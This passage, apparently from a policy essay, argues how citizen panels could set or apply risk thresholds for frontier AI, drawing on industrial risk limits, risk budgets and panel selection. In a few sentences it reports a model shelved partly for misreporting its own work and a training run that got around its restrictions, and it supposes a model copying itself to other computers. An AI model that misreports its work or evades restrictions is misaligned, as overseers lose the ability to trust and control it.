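Each part of the limit can greatly change how strict it is. For example, a 1 in 10,000 chance each year adds up to about 1% over a century. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) points out that a twelve-month period would suit companies' planning but could miss a biological weapon that takes years to develop. The panel would also have to decide which harms to attribute to a model. One option the paper describes is to count only direct effects, which would include a terrorist's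 use of the model but not the harm to workers it displaced.

### How other fields set their limits

The Federal Aviation Administration's limit for each kind of failure that would prevent an aircraft from flying on and landing safely is one per billion flight hours. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) converts this to one failure in about 114,000 years of continuous flight. Regulators started with a record of roughly one serious accident per million flight hours, with about a tenth of these accidents due to faults in the aircraft's systems. They decided that new designs should do no worse, which allowed one accident from system faults per ten million hours. They then assumed that an aircraft has about 100 ways to fail catastrophically and divided the allowance equally among them.

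The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, whose members the president appoints and the Senate confirms, adopted its safety goals in 1986 after consulting the public. The first goal is that people living within a mile of a nuclear plant should face a risk of quick death from a reactor accident no greater than 0.1% of their risk of dying in all other accidents. The commission estimated the risk from other accidents at about 1 in 2,000 a year, so the goal is about 1 in 2 million a year. A second goal limits cancer deaths in a similar way. According to Koessler and colleagues, the commission uses its goals to judge whether plants in general need new safety requirements.

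In *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001), Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), gives two limits for risks that others impose on members of the public. An annual chance of death above 1 in 10,000 is intolerable, and one below 1 in a million is broadly acceptable. Between these limits, whoever creates the risk must keep reducing it until the cost of going further would be grossly out of proportion to the benefit.

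HSE has another limit for accidents that kill many people at once. The chance of an accident at a major industrial site killing 50 or more people should not exceed 1 in 5,000 a year. This figure comes from a political decision about one place, Canvey Island on the Thames, where people lived beside a cluster of hazardous industrial plants. Parliament discussed reports on the danger, and ministers judged that the risk was just tolerable after improvements.

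HSE treats all these figures as guidelines, and public opinion can override them. After four young people died on a canoeing trip in Lyme Bay in 1993, the government began licensing adventure centres, although the historical risk of death was low. A public consultation had shown that people wanted the stricter rules.

The Netherlands used a formula for group risk. The chance that an accident at one installation kills *N* or more people should be below

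10⁻³ / *N*² per year.

Under the Dutch risk line for hazardous sites, an accident that kills 10 people should be rarer than 1 in 100,000 a year, and one that kills 100 should be rarer than 1 in 10 million. *New Safety Standards for Coastal Flood Defences in the Netherlands*, by Jonkman, Jongejan and colleagues, reports that the government first developed this line for filling stations that sold liquefied petroleum gas, and later applied it to all major hazardous sites. The line was a reference value, not a strict limit. TU Delft's engineering textbook *Safety Standards* explains that authorities had to justify the risk from a site even if it was below the line. Under newer rules, authorities choose protective measures for "attention areas" around hazardous sites, according to Omgevingsweb.

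These limits vary widely. At 50 deaths, the Dutch limit is a probability of 1 in 2.5 million a year, and the British limit is 500 times higher. Koessler and colleagues cite a survey in which the acceptable probability of an accident killing 1,000 people ranged from 1 in a million to 1 in 100 billion a year, depending on the industry and country. Some of this variation may reflect how regulators use the numbers. *Tolerable or Acceptable* (Ale, 2005) compares Britain with the Netherlands and warns that identical figures can mean different things under different legal systems. It also finds that the two countries have very similar levels of risk in the end.

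### Applying the limits to an event that kills everyone

A panel could apply these limits to an AI catastrophe that killed all 8 billion people. The results below are simple extrapolations that none of the regulators has made or endorsed.

HSE's limits for individuals apply directly to an event that kills everyone, because each person's chance of dying in it equals the chance that it happens. For the Dutch line, *N* is 8 × 10⁹, so the limit is 10⁻³ / (8 × 10⁹)², or about 1.6 × 10⁻²³ a year.

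The square in the Dutch formula greatly affects the limit. TU Delft writes such lines as *C* / *N*^α, where *C* sets the overall strictness and α sets how fast the limit falls as deaths rise. With α = 2, an accident that kills ten times as many people must be a hundred times rarer, while with α = 1, which engineers call risk-neutral, it must be only ten times rarer. A risk-neutral line that matches the Dutch one at 10 deaths gives a limit of about 10⁻¹⁴ for 8 billion deaths. The table also includes a risk-neutral line that matches the British limit at 50 deaths.

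| Rule | Highest chance per year of an event that kills everyone | Expected deaths per year at that limit |
|---|---|---|
| British individual limit, intolerable above | 1 in 10,000 | 800,000 |
| British individual limit, broadly acceptable below | 1 in a million | 8,000 |
| Risk-neutral line from the British group limit | about 10⁻¹² | 0.01 |
| Risk-neutral line from the Dutch value at 10 deaths | about 10⁻¹⁴ | 0.0001 |
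| Dutch line | about 1.6 × 10⁻²³ | about 10⁻¹³ |

The first limit is about 6 quintillion times the last. At the Dutch limit, the catastrophe would happen on average once in a period several trillion times the age of the universe. People already face much larger natural risks. An asteroid like the one that killed the dinosaurs hits the Earth roughly once in 100 million years. No developer could show that its model met any of the last three limits. But the first limit would allow an expected 800,000 deaths a year, about two-thirds as many as die on the world's roads.

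Regulators drew the group lines for industrial sites where an accident might kill tens or thousands of people. HSE warns that its own group limit may not suit even a burst dam or a crush in a sports stadium. A panel therefore can't use the table to find the right number, but it can see which value judgements produce the gap.

The largest question is whether a death matters more when many people die together. The individual limits ignore this, as they are the same whether an accident kills one person or everyone. Jonkman and colleagues explain the concern behind group limits by noting that many small accidents can pass almost unnoticed, while one large accident can shock a nation. That reason doesn't apply to extinction, because nobody would be left to be shocked. The loss of future generations would be a better reason for a panel to set a stricter limit for extinction, though a panel that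 gave those generations no weight might keep to the individual limits.

Even the individual limits span a hundredfold range, and to choose within it the panel could ask whether people chose the risk and what they get from it. TU Delft describes a Dutch proposal that multiplies a baseline of 1 in 10,000 a year by a factor for each activity. The factor is 100 for mountain climbing, 1 for driving, 0.1 for living in a flood-prone area, and 0.01 for living near a factory that brings no benefit to its neighbours. If a panel thought AI was like living in a flood-prone area, an involuntary risk with some benefit, its limit would be 1 in 100,000 a year.

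A panel could also refuse to name any acceptable probability. HSE believes that society regards some consequences as too extreme to risk, "however small the likelihood". But nobody can prove that a risk is zero, so a refusal would effectively ban any model that might conceivably cause such a disaster.

The choice of limit matters less if the risk is as high as some employees of AI developers believe. Evan Hubinger's estimate implies a risk of 1% a year or more, at least 100 times the highest limit in the table. A panel that believed him could reject that level of risk without deciding how much worse extinction is than other disasters. It would need to decide this only if it thought the risk might be below 1 in 10,000 a year.

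### Turning a risk limit into a test of abilities

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to define thresholds for intolerable risk, and 27 countries and the EU announced that they intended to do so too (Raman, Madkour and colleagues, *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence*, 2025). But the companies could meet this promise with capability thresholds. In early 2025, Campos and colleagues wrote that no developer had explicitly set a risk tolerance in terms of probability and severity. For example, OpenAI's "critical" level for cyber capability doesn't include a probability or a time period.

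The final version of the EU's code of practice, from July 2025, requires companies that sign it to define risk tiers based on a model's capabilities and to leave a safety margin when they decide whether a risk is acceptable. They may add risk estimates to these criteria, but don't have to.

Koessler and colleagues recommend using risk thresholds to help set capability thresholds. First, someone sets the acceptable risk. Analysts then build a risk model, which lists the steps that lead from an AI model's abilities to the harm, with a probability for each. Finally, they work out the level of ability at which the risk would exceed the limit, and which safeguards would bring it back down.

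Here is an example with invented numbers. A panel decides that a single model may add no more than a 1 in 100,000 chance per year of a biological attack that kills over a million people. Analysts believe that five groups a year attempt such an attack, and that each has a one-in-a-million chance of success without AI. If the model raises each group's chance to *q*, the added risk is about

5 × (*q* − 10⁻⁶) per year.

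This reaches the panel's limit when *q* is three in a million. The capability threshold is therefore reached when a model triples a group's chance of success, and evaluators would have to find laboratory tasks that show when a model can help that much. A stronger model that raised the chance to 1 in 10,000 would add a risk of about 1 in 2,000 a year. The developer could release it only with safeguards that removed about 98% of the added risk.

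Campos and colleagues describe the same relationship between the tolerated risk, the model's measured ability and the strength of the safeguards. Fixing two determines the third. They would ideally express the tolerated risk as probability multiplied by severity. For deaths, this is again the risk-neutral line, which treats a one-in-a-million chance of killing 8 billion people as no worse than the certain death of 8,000. A panel that disagreed would have to set a separate, lower probability for extinction.

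Both groups of researchers want public authorities to set the limit. Koessler and colleagues consider regulators the most legitimate choice, and Campos and colleagues add that regulators should use democratically legitimate processes. Until regulators set a limit, both groups would have developers publish their own tolerances after consulting the public. Khlaaf and Myers West (2025), in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, object that AI companies have taken this decision away from democratic institutions. They cite Chauncey Starr, a nuclear engineer and a founder of risk analysis, who held that in a democracy a technologist's job ends with measuring the risk. A citizen panel could fit all these views if the panel chose the limit and a regulator converted that limit into tests.

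Heidy Khlaaf supports risk thresholds, though she calls estimates of extinction risk unscientific. These positions are compatible because she and Sarah Myers West are mainly concerned with AI in weapons and critical infrastructure, where engineers can specify what a system is for and what counts as a failure. Both are much harder to specify for a general-purpose chatbot.

### Dividing a risk budget among models

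If a panel sets a risk limit for the whole industry, someone has to divide it among the models. Suppose the limit is a 1 in 10,000 chance of catastrophe per year and there are 20 frontier models. With equal shares, each model's limit is 1 in 200,000 per year. If the panel instead allowed 1 in 10,000 for each model, the industry's total could reach about 1 in 500.

American regulators of rocket launches once limited the risks from debris, toxic gas and blast to 30 in a million each. Koessler and colleagues report that the regulators replaced these limits with a combined limit of 100 in a million to simplify licensing. The total hardly changed, but a launch company could now accept more risk from debris if it reduced the risk from gas. A combined AI limit would similarly let a developer offset a higher cyber risk with a lower biological one.

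The Dutch group-risk line can also be derived from a national budget. For rare, large accidents, the method that TU Delft describes mainly limits the standard deviation of the country's yearly deaths, a measure of how much the total varies from year to year. If each of *M* independent sites has a yearly chance *p* of an accident that kills *n* people, the standard deviation is about *n*√(*Mp*). With the values that reproduce the Dutch line, it may not exceed one death, so

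*p* ≤ 1 / (*Mn*²).

For 1,000 sites, this gives the 10⁻³ in the Dutch formula. With 20 frontier models, each model's share of the risk budget would be 50 times larger, but the limit for an event that kills 8 billion people would still be below 10⁻²¹ a year. Whether to square the number of deaths therefore affects the limit far more than the number of models does.

Dividing a risk budget equally among models would be difficult because nobody knows in advance how many models developers will release. It would also reward a company for releasing several slightly different models. The regulator could instead give each company a share to use as it chooses, but would have to keep some of the budget back for new companies. The shares would also have to cover training and internal use, or companies could run dangerous models privately without using any of their share.

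Adding up the risks from separate AI models can be misleading when the models fail together. Jonkman and colleagues note that in the North Sea flood of 1953, Dutch defences broke in about 140 places, across roughly ten of the areas that the country now protects separately. AI models trained in similar ways may share weaknesses. If one trick defeated the safeguards on many models, several attacks could follow in the same year and kill more people than the separate estimates would suggest.

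The regulator must also decide what to compare each model with. For dangers that already exist, such as cyberattacks, Koessler and colleagues would usually count only the risk that a model adds. But if rivals' models already offer similar help to criminals, a new one may seem to add almost nothing. Every company could then pass while the total risk kept rising. Koessler and colleagues warn that a company might even justify reckless behaviour by pointing to what it expects its competitors to release. A shared risk limit for the whole industry would cap the total, although the regulator would still have to decide whose share a risk should count towards when several models create it together.

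### Why the estimates are too weak to decide a release

Koessler and colleagues don't think a risk threshold should decide by itself whether a company may release a model. Risk is hard to estimate because there have been few incidents to learn from, and researchers don't understand well how AI systems work or why they fail. The relevant information is also split between companies, which know what their models can do, and governments, which hold the intelligence about who might misuse them. In the biological example, if there were 50 groups instead of five, the model would reach the panel's limit by raising each group's chance of success by 20% instead of tripling it. The capability threshold would then be much lower, even though the panel's view of acceptable risk hadn't changed.

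Risk estimates can vary widely even in industries with much more experience than AI. Jonkman and colleagues report that estimates for Dutch industrial sites differed by orders of magnitude, depending on the engineers' judgement and the model they used, so the government prescribed a single risk model that left little room for interpretation. A prescribed model for AI would stop developers from picking the most favourable method, but if it left out an important danger, every estimate would be too low.

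Aviation regulators can compare their calculations with millions of flights, but experience can't confirm a limit on the risk of human extinction in this way. Showing from experience alone, with 95% confidence, that an event has less than a 1 in 10,000 chance of happening each year would take about 30,000 years without the event.

A strict limit also gives companies a reason to produce low estimates. Koessler and colleagues suggest using outside assessors and asking different people to estimate each stage of an attack, so that nobody can easily steer the final figure. They would treat the limit as one consideration among several. If an estimate exceeded it, for example, the company might have to notify its regulator or run further tests.

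Even a rough numerical limit lets a regulator compare biological and cyber risks on the same scale, and makes it harder for a company to decide after testing that whatever it found was acceptable. It can also settle some cases even when risk estimates are uncertain. If the limit is 1 in 100,000 and credible estimates range from 1 in 100 to 1 in 10,000, the model exceeds the limit whichever estimate is right.

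A limit is hard to apply when the risk estimates fall on both sides of it. Raman and colleagues caution that estimates for rare catastrophes may give a very broad range instead of a clear line, and they recommend thresholds with a margin of safety. Suppose the estimates run from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in a million and the limit is again 1 in 100,000. Because the model passes on the lowest estimate but fails on the highest, a panel would also have to say how confident the assessors must be that the risk is below its limit. If it left that decision to the regulator or the developer, they could approve or block many models without changing the panel's number.

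## Standing thresholds or sign-off on each release

A citizen panel could set a standing threshold, a risk limit that experts then apply to every later model. Alternatively, citizens could decide themselves whether to sign off on each model before its release.

A standing threshold takes months to make but is quick to apply. Its main weakness is that experts have to judge whether a model meets it, so they make the real decision in doubtful cases. A threshold also covers only the dangers that the panel thought of. OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra partly because the model misreported its own work, and a limit on biological or cyber attacks would not have covered that. A panel that sets a threshold in advance also can't weigh the benefits of a model that doesn't exist yet.

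Sign-off on each release lets citizens weigh a particular model's dangers against its benefits and respond to surprising test results. But separate panels may judge the same risk differently, and a developer could exploit this by tweaking a risky model after each refusal and resubmitting it. If each panel independently had a 30% chance of approving the model, the chance of approval within three submissions would be 66%. Each panel would also see only one model's risk, so the total risk from all releases could grow without any panel having accepted it.

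Specialists in deliberation generally advise against giving citizen panels decisions like sign-off on each release. Chwalisz and Česnulaitytė, in a 2020 report for the OECD, reproduce a checklist from the Kettering Foundation, which studies democracy. According to the checklist, an issue is unsuitable for public deliberation if it is purely technical, needs only a yes or no, or requires an immediate response. Sign-off on an AI model comes close to meeting all three conditions.

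The advice has exceptions, though. In Citizens' Initiative Reviews in the United States, panels drawn by lot spend about four consecutive days examining a ballot measure before voters accept or reject it. A panel on AI could also avoid a bare yes or no by deciding on what conditions, if any, a developer may release its model. For example, it might allow release only to vetted customers.

### How many panels sign-off would need

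The research group Epoch AI combines more than 50 benchmarks into the Epoch Capabilities Index, a single measure of what language models can do. In July 2026 it reported that 17 models had taken the lead on this index since February 2024, and that the median lead lasted about seven weeks. The mean is also seven weeks, excluding the current leader's unfinished run. Epoch AI counts any increase in the top score as a change of leader, so a count of clear improvements would be somewhat lower.

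A panel that examined only models that took the lead would miss most releases. *Big 5 AI Vendor Roundup* (Tauschek and Wong, 2026) lists five releases in the first days of September: GPT-6 Astra from OpenAI, Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 from Anthropic, and Gemini 3.8 Flash and a cyber version of it from Google. OpenAI also released GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna and GPT-6.1 Sol that month, according to *एआई की रेस हुई तेज* (2026) in the Indian newspaper Amar Ujala. Anthropic added Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September, bringing the month's total to at least nine. Amar Ujala counts 44 major models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta between January and 18 November, or nearly one a week.

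These totals depend on what counts as a separate model. TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026) describes Claude Mythos 5.2 as the same underlying model as Claude Fable 5.2, with fewer safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology. Mythos is the more dangerous of the two, and Anthropic offers it only to organisations it has verified. Approval would therefore have to cover the safeguards and the permitted users as well as the model, even if an organiser wanted to save time by having one panel approve both.

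Panels are much slower than this. Chwalisz and Česnulaitytė examined 289 cases, nearly all from 1986 to 2019, and found that most took six to seven months from start to finish, though many records lack details of timing. Half the panels needed at least 12 weeks of preparation, and nearly all needed at least five. Recruitment by a two-stage lottery took three to eight weeks and could overlap with preparation. Members then met for an average of 3.7 full days over 6.6 weeks.

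The average number of panels running at once is the number of models that arrive each week multiplied by the number of weeks each panel takes. If a new leading model arrives every seven weeks and a panel takes 28 weeks, an average of 28 / 7 = 4 panels will be running at once. The table shows this average for three release rates and three panel lengths.

| Time for each panel | New leaders only, one every 7 weeks | Four companies in 2026, 44 models in 46 weeks | September 2026, nine models in a month |
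|---|---|---|---|
| 28 weeks, the usual process from the start | 4 | 27 | 59 |
| 6.6 weeks, the usual meetings with recruitment and preparation already done | 1 | 6 | 14 |
| 1 week, four days of meetings in a row | 0.14 | 1 | 2 |

A country could find enough panel members even for the largest of these numbers. A year of releases at September's pace would require about 110 panels, or 11,000 people if each had 100 members. Experts would be much harder to find. TecAdmin lists eight releases from 9 to 18 November, and eight panels meeting at nearly the same time would compete for the same few independent specialists.

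The delay would be a bigger problem than the number of panels. If every release waited 28 weeks, companies could still release as many models a year as before, but each would reach the public half a year late. In that time, about four new leading models could appear inside the companies. The panel would be deciding on a model that its developer had already replaced internally.

Even a quick new panel would take about six weeks, with five weeks of preparation followed by several consecutive days of meetings. That is longer than the 30-day voluntary federal review. Sign-off on individual releases is therefore practical only with people already chosen by lot and given basic training, and probably only for a minority of models.

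A standing threshold needs far fewer panels than sign-off on each release. If one panel set a limit that lasted two years, evaluators could apply it to about 15 new leading models, or about 100 models at the 2026 rate. But four new leading models might appear while the panel was still working on its limit, so a regulator would need an interim limit. Landemore similarly suggests starting her AI constitution with a quick draft that slower and more representative bodies could later replace.

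### What approval at release would miss

Sign-off at release doesn't cover training or internal use, so while a panel deliberates, the developer can use the model internally and have it help build the next one. A standing threshold could cover training and internal use, because evaluators can apply the same limit several times during training and again before employees get access.

A release is also irreversible if the developer publishes the model's weights, the numbers that store what it learned in training. Anyone can then copy the model, so a later panel can't withdraw it. Epoch AI's table gives a score of 152.7 to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026. Google's Gemini 3 Pro, available only through Google's servers, had scored 153.4 on its release in November 2025. Both scores have margins of error several points wide, but they suggest that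 a freely downloadable model caught up in about seven months, roughly as long as an ordinary panel takes. If an American panel had spent those months deciding to refuse Gemini 3 Pro, people could have downloaded a similar model soon after the verdict.

Developers and users can also change a model after release by fine-tuning it (training it further on new examples). MeriTalk reports that Gottheimer's bill would require another government review before a developer deploys a model with "substantial modifications". Someone would have to define "substantial", and a developer could make many small changes that each escape review but together produce a different model. The safest rule would be to compare each update with the version the panel approved, not with the previous update, though no such rule could control what other people do with open weights.

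Models can become more dangerous when they work together. AI agents are systems that use a model to carry out tasks with little supervision, and several of them can divide up a job and check one another's work. Newman and colleagues cite a study in which a team of agents did 4.3 times as well as single agents on a test of exploiting software vulnerabilities. If a panel set the limit at a 20% success rate on such a test, a model that scored 10% alone would pass, but a team with that advantage would score 43%. Evaluators therefore need to test teams too, including teams that combine models from different companies. When sign-off covers only individual models, nobody is responsible for testing these combinations.

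### Four tasks for an assembly

*What an AI citizens assembly should and should not decide*, an essay posted to an online forum in August 2026 under the name Xiyue, separates four tasks that people often lump together as AI governance: setting values, diagnosing technical incidents, choosing an emergency response, and reviewing afterwards whether institutions acted legitimately.

Xiyue thinks assemblies are exceptionally well suited to setting values, including deciding how much risk a society will bear for the sake of its aims. That decision doesn't require diagnosing an urgent fault, so an assembly's slowness is an advantage. Diagnosis has to be quick and requires specialised knowledge, and the details needed to explain a fault may be dangerous to share with a large group. Xiyue therefore considers an assembly a poor way to investigate an incident, but doesn't think citizens are incapable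 of understanding one.

Officials must act quickly in an emergency, but they still need authority from the public. Xiyue proposes that an assembly decide beforehand what officials may do, and that officials then act within those limits. An assembly would later judge whether institutions had kept to the limits and to the values set at the start.

Approving a release combines a technical question about what a model can do with a question about whether the public should accept the result. It isn't one of Xiyue's four tasks, but by Xiyue's reasoning, experts would answer the technical question, which favours a standing threshold followed by review.

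The essay's main example only weakly supports this division of labour. Members of France's climate convention turned an emissions target they had not chosen into concrete policies. An AI assembly would instead choose the target and leave specialists to work out the measures. The convention is good evidence that citizens can handle detailed trade-offs, but weaker evidence that they can set a limit on an unfamiliar risk.

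Diagnosis and values are also harder to separate than Xiyue suggests, because experts who decide how many tests a model must pass are deciding how much risk to accept.

### Triggers and reserve panels

A threshold could include a rule that sends doubtful cases to a panel. Evaluators would pass models clearly within the limit and reject those clearly over it. A panel would meet if credible estimates fell on both sides of the limit, or if tests revealed a danger that the threshold didn't mention. The OECD guide *8 ways to institutionalise deliberative democracy* includes a broader version of this idea, a rule that the public must deliberate before governments make certain types of decision.

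If evaluators could settle nine cases in ten, about five models a year would go to a panel at the 2026 rate of release. Even if each panel took 28 weeks, only two or three would be running at once, compared with 27 if a panel had to sign off on every model.

Organisers could save more time by setting the trigger below the limit. Newman and colleagues report that Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview passed the company's "early warning alert threshold" for cyberattacks in March 2025. Google thought revisions over the next few months might reach its critical level. If the trigger had been set at the early-warning level, recruitment could have started in March, although a few months might still have been too short for a new panel.

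The obvious risk with a trigger is that someone will redefine the threshold after a model crosses it. A company might claim that its test was too sensitive, or a regulator might worry about losing ground to China. Evidence of this would be a change to the threshold, or to the test behind it, dated after the model's first results. OpenAI's April 2025 framework already allowed the company to adjust its requirements in response to a rival's release. The law could prevent retroactive changes by applying any revision only to models whose training had not yet begun.

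Evaluators could also avoid triggering a panel by classifying doubtful cases as clear. This has probably happened if independent evaluators publicly disagree about several models but no panel ever meets.

A reserve panel would make the trigger much faster. Its members would go through the lottery and learn the basics of AI risk in advance, then wait for a case. DemocracyNext, a nonprofit that promotes citizens' assemblies, recommends allowing at least two months to secure official commitment and design the process, and says the lottery can take two more. With a reserve panel, most of this work would already be done. Involve's *What does the standard say?* calls for British assemblies to meet for at least 30 hours, or about four days, and preferably 45 hours. So a reserve panel could decide within a week or two after evaluators finished their tests. Mehr Demokratie's *How to use citizens'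 assemblies permanently*, from a German campaign group, adds that standing bodies cost less because organisers don't have to start from scratch.

The workload limits how long one reserve panel can serve. If a panel spent four days on every new leader, its members would sit for about 60 days over two years. Chwalisz and Česnulaitytė found that ongoing citizens' juries met for an average of 11 days over a similar period. Staying near that average would take five or six reserve panels working in turn, or a trigger that fewer cases met.

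After many cases, reserve members may start to think like the specialists they keep meeting, and stop providing evidence of what the public would accept. Organisers could test for this every year by giving a newly drawn group the same basic training and an old case with its original evidence. If the reserve members consistently accepted more risk than the newcomers, it would be time to replace the reserve members. A difference in only one case might mean that they had learned something from experience.

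### Approval that expires

A panel could approve a model for a fixed period, say a year, after which the developer would have to withdraw it or apply again. This suits AI because people learn a lot about a model once millions have used it. Criminals may find ways around its safeguards, and other companies may build tools that make it more capable.

A one-year approval is a reasonable starting point. At the recent pace, about seven new leaders would appear in that time. TecAdmin reports that Anthropic will not retire Fable 5.2 before 9 November 2027, exactly a year after its release, so a one-year approval would expire just as the company became free to withdraw the model. But if developers applied to renew every approval for a second year, panels would eventually hear about twice as many cases.

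By the end of a one-year approval, hospitals and software companies may depend on the model, and a panel will find it hard to withdraw it. Renewal could then become a formality. A warning sign would be a renewal based on the same evidence as the first approval, with no new tests and no account of what went wrong during the year. A rule that approval lapses unless the developer supplies new evidence would help, provided it also gave customers enough notice to switch.

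Refusing renewal can also increase risk if customers move to a newer model that nobody has used for long. The panel would therefore need evidence about the likely replacement as well as the old model. Expiry does almost nothing for open weights, since copies remain in circulation, so a panel should treat their release as permanent and require a wider margin of safety.

### Emergency limits and later review

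In September OpenAI took about two and a half hours to stop the training run that had got around its restrictions. No panel can meet that quickly, so citizens can influence such a response only by setting limits on it in advance. For example, a panel might recommend a law that lets officials suspend a model for 14 days on written evidence of certain dangers, but requires a vote of the legislature for a longer suspension.

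Under this hypothetical rule, officials would have needed the legislature's approval for the last five of the nineteen days that export controls kept Anthropic's models offline in the summer of 2026. But they could have ignored the rule and used the export law anyway. Officials who rely on another legal power, or who repeatedly extend a temporary suspension, are acting outside the panel's limits.

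The limits could also be too strict. If officials had to collect three signatures before cutting off a model that was copying itself to other computers, they might act too late. A simulated incident would reveal this problem before a real one happened, and the panel could then loosen its rules.

A panel that reviews decisions afterwards has time to hear witnesses and read documents, and doesn't hold up any release. Its main difficulty is getting anyone to act on its findings. Chwalisz and Česnulaitytė had data on how authorities responded to 55 panels. The authorities carried out more than half of the recommendations in 76% of those cases, and none in 11%. This is encouraging, but 55 is a small share of the cases in the database, and authorities may be more willing to report successes. Few of those panels were also judging the conduct of the authority that had convened them.

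Even a government willing to follow a panel's advice can be slow to respond. Melbourne's city council took seven months to consider a 2014 panel's advice on its ten-year budget before adopting nearly all of it. In that time, about four new AI models could take the lead. A review panel would need a legal deadline for the government's reply. If a second review repeated the findings of the first, that would suggest nobody had acted on them.

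Reviewers who know a decision's outcome may also judge the decision by it, even when the outcome was partly luck. A reckless release that happened to do no harm can look sensible, and a careful one that led to an accident can look negligent. If panels met only after accidents, they would never examine reckless decisions that turned out well. A lottery could help here too, by selecting some releases for review whether or not anything went wrong. Reviewing releases that did no harm matters even more when the risk is extinction, because no review could follow a release that caused it.

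## Drawing the panel and setting its voting rule

A panel's verdict depends partly on who sits on it and how many votes an approval needs, whether the panel sets a standing threshold or signs off on single releases. Organisers first need a list of names or addresses to draw from. Electoral registers can miss immigrants, homeless people and non-voters, as Spada and Peixoto (2025) point out in *The Limits of Representativeness in Citizens' Assemblies*. A list of households avoids some of these gaps. But if each household can send only one person, someone who lives alone has a better chance of serving than someone who lives with four other adults.

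### Who accepts an invitation

Most people who receive an invitation turn it down or never reply. Spada and Peixoto found a median acceptance rate of 4% across 343 panels in an OECD database, and the rate was below 11% in nine cases out of ten. A controversial subject can raise the rate. The organisers of a British assembly on Brexit in 2017 contacted 5,000 people, and 1,155 of them agreed to enter the lottery.

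A low response could skew the opinions on the panel, because people's stated reasons for refusing may also affect their opinions. These reasons include alienation from politics, dislike of public meetings, and a belief that the panel will change nothing. A low response would do little harm if people refused at random.

*Representative Personalities* (Bechtold, Gangl and colleagues, 2024) studied 14,999 invitations to a series of Austrian assemblies on pandemic policy. The odds of accepting were about 2.4 times as high for people who had finished academic secondary school. Organisers can correct for education with quotas, but other differences are harder to see. Assembly members averaged 3.95 on a five-point scale of how far people feel in control of what happens to them, compared with 3.50 for respondents to a national survey. The national survey was aimed at people under 60, so age may explain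 part of the gap. People who feel more in control might also be more confident that engineers can control AI, though nobody has tested this.

Bechtold and colleagues also tried a different invitation letter, which stressed that every point of view mattered, to encourage people who feel excluded from politics. It raised acceptance by around 17% and attracted people who felt less in control, but a gap remained, and the letter worked mainly on the better educated.

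Compulsory service would raise the response rate further, and it is realistic for a panel that sits for four days. It wouldn't remove the bias completely, because even though jury service is compulsory in the United States, Spada and Peixoto note that American juries often have too many white, older and educated members.

### Quotas and equal chances

Without quotas, a lottery among volunteers reproduces whatever bias the volunteers have. Lisbon's citizens' assembly did not stratify its selection, and *Who Participates in Deliberative Democracy (and Does it Matter)* finds that its members more often had white-collar jobs and more formal education.

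Quotas correct this by giving volunteers unequal chances. Flanigan, Gölz and Procaccia (2023), in *Mini-Public Selection*, imagine that 18% of the public is not very concerned about climate change, but only 5% of the volunteers are. Suppose 1,000 people volunteer for 100 seats. To match the public, organisers must pick 18 of the 50 volunteers who are not very concerned, so each has a 36% chance of selection. The other 950 compete for 82 seats, so each has a chance of less than 9%.

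A panel on AI would need a similar quota for attitudes, because people who already worry about AI are probably more likely to volunteer. But organisers can't check what a volunteer really thinks. In this example, someone who pretended to be unconcerned would roughly quadruple her chance of a seat.

A computer program then has to find a panel that meets all the quotas. In *Fair algorithms for selecting citizens' assemblies*, Flanigan, Gölz and colleagues (2021) compared two such programs on the volunteers for ten real panels. The older program, LEGACY, filled the seats one at a time, picking at random among people who seemed unlikely to break a quota later. For nine of the ten panels, it left some volunteers with almost no chance of selection.

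The newer program, LEXIMIN, builds a set of panels that all meet the quotas, gives each panel a probability, and then draws one. It sets the probabilities to make the lowest chance of selection among the volunteers as high as possible, then the second-lowest, and so on. In the case with the most volunteers, 1,727 people volunteered for 110 seats, so an equal chance would have been 6.4%. The volunteer least likely to be selected had at most a 0.03% chance under LEGACY, compared with 2.6% under LEXIMIN.

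LEXIMIN spreads the probability over only a few panels, so some volunteers may nearly always be chosen together. In *Maximally Random Sortition*, de Azevedo and Gölz (2026) make every panel that meets the quotas equally likely. Their method has the same effect as drawing 100 names at random, checking the quotas, and starting again until a draw passes. It worked for 78 of 86 real panels. It gives volunteers less equal chances than LEXIMIN, but a second version can keep LEXIMIN's chances and make the draw as random as possible within them. A less predictable draw makes bribery harder because nobody knows in advance whom to approach, which is a good reason to use the second version for a panel on AI.

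Quotas on single traits don't ensure that combinations of those traits are well represented. *Neutralizing Self-Selection Bias in Sampling for Sortition* (2020) gives the example of a panel with the right number of women and of young people but too few young women. Representing every combination soon becomes impossible. Five groups each for age, income, education and region, and two for sex, produce 5⁴ × 2 = 1,250 combinations.

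### How many members

Suppose that 55% of the public would approve a release after hearing the evidence. If a panel of *n* people is a random sample and its members vote independently, the chance that a majority approves is

Σ C(*n*, *k*) × 0.55^*k* × 0.45^(*n* − *k*), summed over every *k* above *n*/2,

where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* people from *n*. The result is about 53% for a panel of 12, 82% for a panel of 100 and 97% for a panel of 350. For a panel of 40, the median size in the OECD database, it is 68%. Small panels do better when opinion is less divided. If 70% of the public would approve, a panel of 12 has an 88% chance of a majority in favour.

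The formula does not account for bias among the people who accept invitations. Suppose that only 45% of the public would approve the release, but that 6% of these people accept invitations, compared with 4% of everyone else. About 55% of the volunteers would then approve. A panel of 350 drawn from them would have a 97% chance of approving a release that most of the public opposes, and a larger panel would be even more likely to make this mistake.

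The formula also assumes that members don't influence one another, although deliberation is supposed to change minds. One persuasive member or a poor facilitator can move a whole room. Statisticians adjust for this with a correlation *r*, which measures how well one member's vote predicts another's. A panel of *n* people then provides as much information as

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

independent people. If *r* is only 0.05, a panel of 350 is worth about 19 independent people. Five separate panels of 70 would be worth about 79 in total. Organisers who can afford 350 members would therefore learn more from several panels than from a single large one.

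### Majority, two-thirds or unanimity

The voting rule affects whether a panel is more likely to wrongly approve a release that most of the public would refuse after the same hearings, or to wrongly refuse one that most would approve. The table gives the chance that a panel of 100 approves a release, again assuming a random sample and independent votes.

| Share of the public that would approve | Simple majority (51 votes) | Two-thirds (67 votes) | Unanimity |
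|---|---|---|---|
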